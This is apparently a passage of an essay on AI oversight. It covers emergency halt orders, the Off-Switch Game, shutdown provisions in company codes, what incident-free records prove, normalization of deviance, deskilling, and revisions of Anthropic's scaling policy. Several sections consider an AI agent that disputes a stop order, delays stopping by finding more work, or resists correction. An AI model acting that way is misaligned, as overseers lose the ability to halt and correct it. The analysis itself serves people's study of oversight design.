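Perez suggests that emergency orders to halt AI should state their reasons, list the conditions for restarting the system, name who can certify that those conditions are met, and expire after a short period unless officials justify them again. This works well when the halt rests on an unconfirmed suspicion, but less well if testing that suspicion takes longer than the order lasts. If a biological safety test needs six weeks and the order expires after one, officials would need to be able to renew it by showing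 that the test is under way and the suspicion is still reasonable. After a confirmed fault, it would be better to keep the system off until its maker shows that the fault is fixed.

A system that is off also provides no new evidence about how it behaves in use. The hospital could avoid this by running the triage model in the background while nurses sort patients by hand, then comparing the two. If the model still ranks confused elderly patients too low, the test will not have harmed anyone. The AI Kill Switch Act would help preserve older evidence by requiring developers to keep the model and its usage data when they carry out an order, but it sets no conditions for a restart.

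### Whether a model may ask why

Should someone have to give an AI agent a reason before it has to stop? The agent might understand the order and disagree with it, for instance because it is halfway through moving patient records and stopping would leave some of them missing.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017) studies a version of this problem. A robot can act, switch itself off, or wait and let a human decide whether to switch it off. It is designed to serve the human's preferences but is uncertain what they are. Suppose its plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the human and a 40% chance of doing 10 worth of harm. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the human knows whether the plan is good and will stop only a bad one, waiting is worth 6 on average, because she keeps the benefit and avoids the harm. The robot therefore has a good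 reason to let her switch it off, even if she never explains herself, because her decision to do so is evidence that the plan is bad.

This reason weakens as the human makes more mistakes. If she misjudges good and bad plans alike with probability e, waiting is worth 6 − 10e. Once she is wrong more than 40% of the time, the robot does better by acting. A robot that is certain its plan is good gains nothing by waiting, even for a perfect human. So a model that obeys only because it treats the order as information will be least likely to stop when it is most confident, including when it is confidently wrong. A model allowed to require a convincing reason before stopping has the same weakness, and it can also keep working during the argument.

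Perez describes a proof by Benavoli and colleagues that no ordinary scale of costs and benefits can make disobeying a stop command always unacceptable, so the designer has to rank the command above every other objective. Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its own models takes roughly that approach. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026) reports that the draft puts human control above finishing a task and requires models to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, but intends a revised version to guide development from 2027.

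Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, leaves more room for disagreement. Claude may object through legitimate channels, but it must not resist correction or shutdown by lying, sabotage or trying to escape. Anthropic also commits to explaining its reasoning to Claude rather than just giving orders. It thus accepts some duty to give reasons, but Claude can't make its compliance depend on them.

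An agent moving a hospital's patient records can still warn that an abrupt stop would leave some of them missing. The hospital should decide beforehand whether a stop command means "stop now" or "finish this record and stop", because an agent that makes this choice itself could keep delaying the stop by finding more work to finish. The agent's designers also need a way to check who sent the command, or an intruder could shut down the hospital's systems with a false one. Perez would keep that check and the switch itself outside the agent's control, so that the agent can't decide whether a valid order applies to it or disable the mechanism that carries out the order.

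## How burdens shift over time

In a hospital, the burden of justification can shift within two years even if the rule assigning it is carefully written and never changes. Suppose two hospitals buy the same triage model, and each estimates a 10% chance that it is faulty, meaning that it seriously harms one patient in 1,000. One hospital leaves the model on, while the other switches it off as a precaution.

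The first hospital uses the model on 500 patients a week, so after six weeks it has used it on 3,000. A faulty model would have only about a 5% chance of harming none of them. If nobody has been harmed, the hospital can therefore lower its estimate of the probability that the model is faulty from 10% to just over half a percent. A nurse who suspects a fault now needs evidence about 20 times as likely to come from a faulty model as from a sound one to bring the estimate back to 10%. At the second hospital the estimate is still 10%, and the model's sponsor has no patient results to cite as evidence.

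The first hospital is reasoning correctly, because a clean record is evidence. But if the second hospital stopped a sound model, nothing will happen there to reveal the mistake.

### What a clean record can prove

Surgeons have the same problem with complications they haven't seen yet. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends a rule of thumb that also applies to AI tests without a failure. After n operations without the complication, the 95% upper limit on its probability is about 3/n, provided that n is above 30. If each operation carries a risk p, the chance of n operations without the complication is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

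A surgeon with 100 good outcomes can rule out a complication rate above 3%, but not one of 2%. To show that a triage model seriously harms fewer than one patient in 10,000, the hospital needs about 30,000 patients without an incident, which takes 60 weeks. This assumes that staff notice every case of serious harm. If they notice only one in three, the same record shows only that the model seriously harms fewer than about one patient in 3,300.

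An upper limit is also a poor substitute for a best estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that people who use the 95% limit to be conservative can make worse decisions. Suppose an old model has harmed 150 of 30,000 patients, a rate of 0.5%, and a new one has harmed none of 300. The upper limit for the new model is 1%, so a cautious director keeps the old one. Her caution favours whichever system has been running longer. If she had no other information and started by treating every possible rate as equally likely, her best estimate for the new model would be about 0.33%, below the old model's 0.5%.

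Updates weaken the record further. If the vendor changes the model every month, each version treats only about 2,200 patients, enough to support a limit of roughly one in 700. The hospital can combine data from different versions only by assuming that no update made the model more dangerous, which is what it wanted to find out. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) relies partly on a similar assumption. It cites the company's experience with earlier models as one reason to think new models are unlikely to have severe hidden misalignment. The report also offers other arguments and lists as a limitation that capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale.

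For a rare catastrophe, a clean record proves even less. Suppose people use a chatbot a billion times in a year and no catastrophe follows. The upper limit on the risk is then three in a billion per use. If the risk were that high, another billion uses would bring a 95% chance of at least one catastrophe. The true risk may be far lower, but the record alone can't show that. The uses also differ, so a billion requests for recipes and cover letters reveal little about what happens when a competent person asks for help with a pathogen.

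### Getting used to warning signs

Before Challenger's last launch, 24 shuttle flights had returned safely. That record was compatible with a risk of up to about 12% per flight, yet NASA's managers treated it as evidence that the damaged O-rings were tolerable.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan tried to explain why in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). In her account, NASA kept repeating the same steps: engineers found damage, officials acknowledged it as a possible danger, reviewers examined the evidence, and officials accepted the risk and launched. Each time, reviewers compared the new damage with what the previous review had accepted, so the limit on acceptable damage gradually rose without anyone deciding to raise it. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* adds that engineers had sealed the joints with heat-resistant putty, and that these repairs seemed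 to work because the shuttle kept coming back. Vaughan called the process the normalization of deviance. It raised the burden on objectors, who now had to show that the latest damage was worse than damage NASA had already flown with.

A hospital could do the same with its triage model. Suppose it investigates whenever the share of patients ranked too low rises by more than one percentage point over the previous quarter. If the share rises by 0.8 points every quarter, it will be 6.4 points higher after two years without triggering an investigation. If the hospital had compared each quarter's share with the share at launch, it would have investigated after six months.

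Vaughan's explanation is contested. Psych Safety's *The Challenger Launch Decision* describes the account she wanted to overturn, in which managers under pressure to keep to the schedule knowingly overrode the engineers. Allinson, in *The "Cog in the Machine" Manifesto*, objects that her version makes the disaster look inevitable and treats the people involved as parts of a machine. The disagreement affects which remedy to choose. A fixed baseline helps people who haven't noticed that their standard has slipped, but it does little about a manager who knowingly ignores the standard, and who should perhaps not make the final decision.

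The two accounts can both be partly right. Years of accepted damage could explain why the engineers' evidence looked thin without excusing the managers who wanted more of it. Vaughan's book can't show how often accepting odd readings is a mistake, because she studied a case that ended in disaster, and organisations accept many odd readings that never hurt anyone.

### Stock phrases and lost skills

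Written reasons can also become formulaic. A reviewer who has accepted "flight risk" or "benefits outweigh risk" 50 times can hardly reject it the 51st time, so the phrase becomes enough to win approval. Kentucky's judges moved back towards their old bail habits while they still had to give reasons. However, hospital counts of empty reasons combine many doctors over long periods, so they can't show how quickly a considered reason turns into a formula. Language models may speed this up, since a nurse who lets one write her justification can submit a fluent paragraph without thinking about the patient.

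Overseers may also lose the knowledge they need to give a good reason. The World Economic Forum commentary *The oversight paradox* describes a hypothetical lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts instead of writing them, and raises the question of when she stops noticing what a contract has left out.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI tool for spotting growths. In examinations done without the tool, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients in the three months before it arrived and in 22.4% in the three months after. Patients were not assigned at random, so a change in the patients or the workload could explain some of the drop.

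Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026) ran a randomised experiment in which 52 programmers were asked to learn an unfamiliar code library, half of them with an AI assistant. Those with the assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for the others, and the gap was largest on questions about finding errors. A short quiz can't show whether the difference lasts. But people who supervise AI-written code have to find errors in it, and some of them will have learned to program with an assistant.

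Deskilling also raises the threshold for a halt. The hospital's 5% threshold assumed that a missed harm was 19 times as bad as a false stop. If nurses get out of practice and triage by hand becomes twice as harmful, the harm of a false stop (F) doubles and the threshold rises to 2/(2 + 19), or about 9.5%. A nurse who wants to stop the model then has to show nearly twice the probability of harm, even though the model is no safer. Regular shifts without the model would keep the threshold lower by keeping nurses in practice, as flying without the autopilot does for pilots.

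### Nine versions of one company's rule

All of these changes can happen without anyone rewriting the rule, but companies can also rewrite it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published policy for catastrophic risks, went through nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026.

In the first version, Anthropic (2023) committed to pausing the development of more capable models, or delaying their release, whenever its safety measures fell behind. It added in a footnote that other companies' dangerous models wouldn't make it acceptable for Anthropic's to be dangerous. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* called the pause commitment perhaps the most notable part of the policy.

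The second version, in October 2024, required more of Anthropic in one respect. The company had previously relied on tests that it specified in advance, but now it had to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough below each danger threshold. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), if the company couldn't make that case, it would act as though the model had crossed the threshold. If it then couldn't show that its stronger safeguards were adequate, it would restrict release and further scaling.

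Other changes made the policy looser. In its log of updates, Anthropic (2026) records that it finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline and then extended the interval to six months because the shorter one had led to rushed work. The delay was minor and the explanation is plausible, but few people who miss a deadline have the power to double it. The second version also broadened an exception that had originally covered only extreme emergencies. Under the broader exception, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent ones.

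The largest change came in February 2026. On February 10, Anthropic wrote that its model Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed the threshold of fully automating an entry-level researcher's work, but that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. Crossing the threshold would have required the company to explain how it had reduced the risk from models with misaligned goals to an acceptable level. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy removed that threshold and kept only a higher one. The timing doesn't prove that Anthropic removed the threshold to avoid giving this explanation. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, had been arguing for it for about a year, and the company still published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6.

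| Version | What Anthropic must show in order to proceed | What happens if it can't |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (2023) | That the safety measures for the model's danger level are in place | It pauses scaling or delays release |
| 2.0 to 2.2 (2024–25) | That the model is well below the danger thresholds, or that stronger safeguards are adequate | It restricts release and further scaling |
| 3.0 to 3.4 (2026) | Whether, and why, it believes the benefits justify the risks | No automatic pause, though it promises delays in some cases that depend on its competitors |

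Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) still recommends that the whole industry make a "strong argument" for safety at each threshold, but the company can't promise to follow that recommendation alone. It does promise to require such an argument of itself when it has a clear lead in developing highly capable models. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe this as a change of baseline. Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards that it could relax if competitors did less, and it now starts from weaker commitments that it strengthens if competitors do more or if it is well ahead. The main change is in what the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy have to find, since they judged the evidence under version 2.2 and usually still do.

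Anthropic (2026) said it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy as version 3.0 because its tests often left it unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold, governments had been slow to act, and one company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. Williams and Freund add that crossing a threshold could be expensive under the old policy, which gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had done so. They disliked the change at first but came to think it better than keeping a promise the company wouldn't honour. They value the new risk reports, in which the company must explain why it went ahead, but point out that Anthropic still largely assesses itself. The blogger TheZvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, also prefers an open retreat to a silent one, but he concludes that the company has replaced hard barriers with arguments that it finds reasonable.

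Practice can move in the opposite direction from the written rule. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay training its latest model by at least six weeks. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that no particular incident prompted the delay. The company also paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls the company's voluntary measures first steps that he hopes to formalize. Until they are formalized, Anthropic can end a pause as freely as it began one. Amodei also wants a law, which no company could revise by itself, that would block models above certain capability thresholds unless safety improves to match.

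### Devices against drift

An expiry date makes somebody justify a system again even if nobody has complained. This works only if the reviewer has time to look properly and the system stops if she isn't satisfied. Congress gave several surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001 an expiry date, then renewed them repeatedly before three lapsed in 2020. A yearly expiry date also suits AI badly if the vendor updates the model every month.

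In aviation, some approvals last until something changes instead of expiring on a set date. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026) describes this rule for software tools that engineers use to certify aircraft systems. If only a tool's surroundings change, the applicant has to show that the new setting is equivalent to the old one. If the tool itself changes, the applicant needs new approval only for the parts that the change affects. A hospital could likewise retest its triage model after every update, and whenever its mix of patients changes, for example because a nearby clinic closed. Aviation's experience shows that engineers can work under such a rule, though nobody has separated its effect on safety from the effects of the industry's other practices. The rule also assumes that people can trace what a change affects, which is much harder with a neural network than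 with ordinary code.

Under provisional approval, a developer may start now if it promises to supply the rest of the proof later. This arrangement depends on the developer losing something if it breaks that promise. Trials promised under accelerated drug approvals have run late, which suggests that a promise alone is weak, though delays have shortened since Congress tightened the rules. For the triage model, the hospital could write the contract so that permission lapses on a set day unless the vendor has delivered the results. Permission would then end without any action from the director, and the vendor would have a reason to hurry.

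Releasing a model in stages works only for harms that show up at the current stage. A pilot with 3,000 patients has a 95% chance of revealing a harm that affects one patient in 1,000, if staff notice it, but only a 3% chance of revealing one that affects one in 100,000. In 2019, OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months because it worried about misuse, and reported at the end that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. It is unclear whether the caution prevented misuse or there was little to prevent. A developer learns more if it decides before each stage what result would make it stop.

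Anthropic's policy is the best-documented attempt to make the burden rise with capability. The company credits it with pushing staff to build better filters against requests for help with weapons, which is some evidence, though self-reported, that such a rule can change behaviour. The approach depends on someone being able to tell when a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic found that its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not make a strong case that they were safe, but the results did not establish that they were dangerous. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but more powerful models arrive before such studies finish. Version 2.2 of the policy treated an unclear result as a crossing, which keeps the burden on the developer in the meantime. The current policy recommends that third parties eventually decide whether developers'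 arguments are good enough, which would also remove some of the temptation to move the thresholds.

Better evidence supports audits of randomly chosen decisions, though it comes from a distant field. The economist Benjamin Olken ran an experiment with more than 600 road projects in Indonesian villages, where government auditors normally checked about 4%. When he told villages that an audit was certain, the share of spending that went missing fell by about eight percentage points. A nurse typing "agree" is different from someone stealing road materials, so the size of the effect won't carry over, but the result suggests that checking one decision in 20 may change little.

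Audits also assume that the auditor can recognise a bad decision. Olken's engineers dug samples out of the finished roads instead of trusting the receipts. A hospital auditor would similarly check what happened to the sampled patients. Anthropic commissions an outside review of its policy about once a year, but only to check whether it followed its main procedures. The reviewer can confirm that the company published its reasons on time, but isn't required to assess whether those reasons were good.
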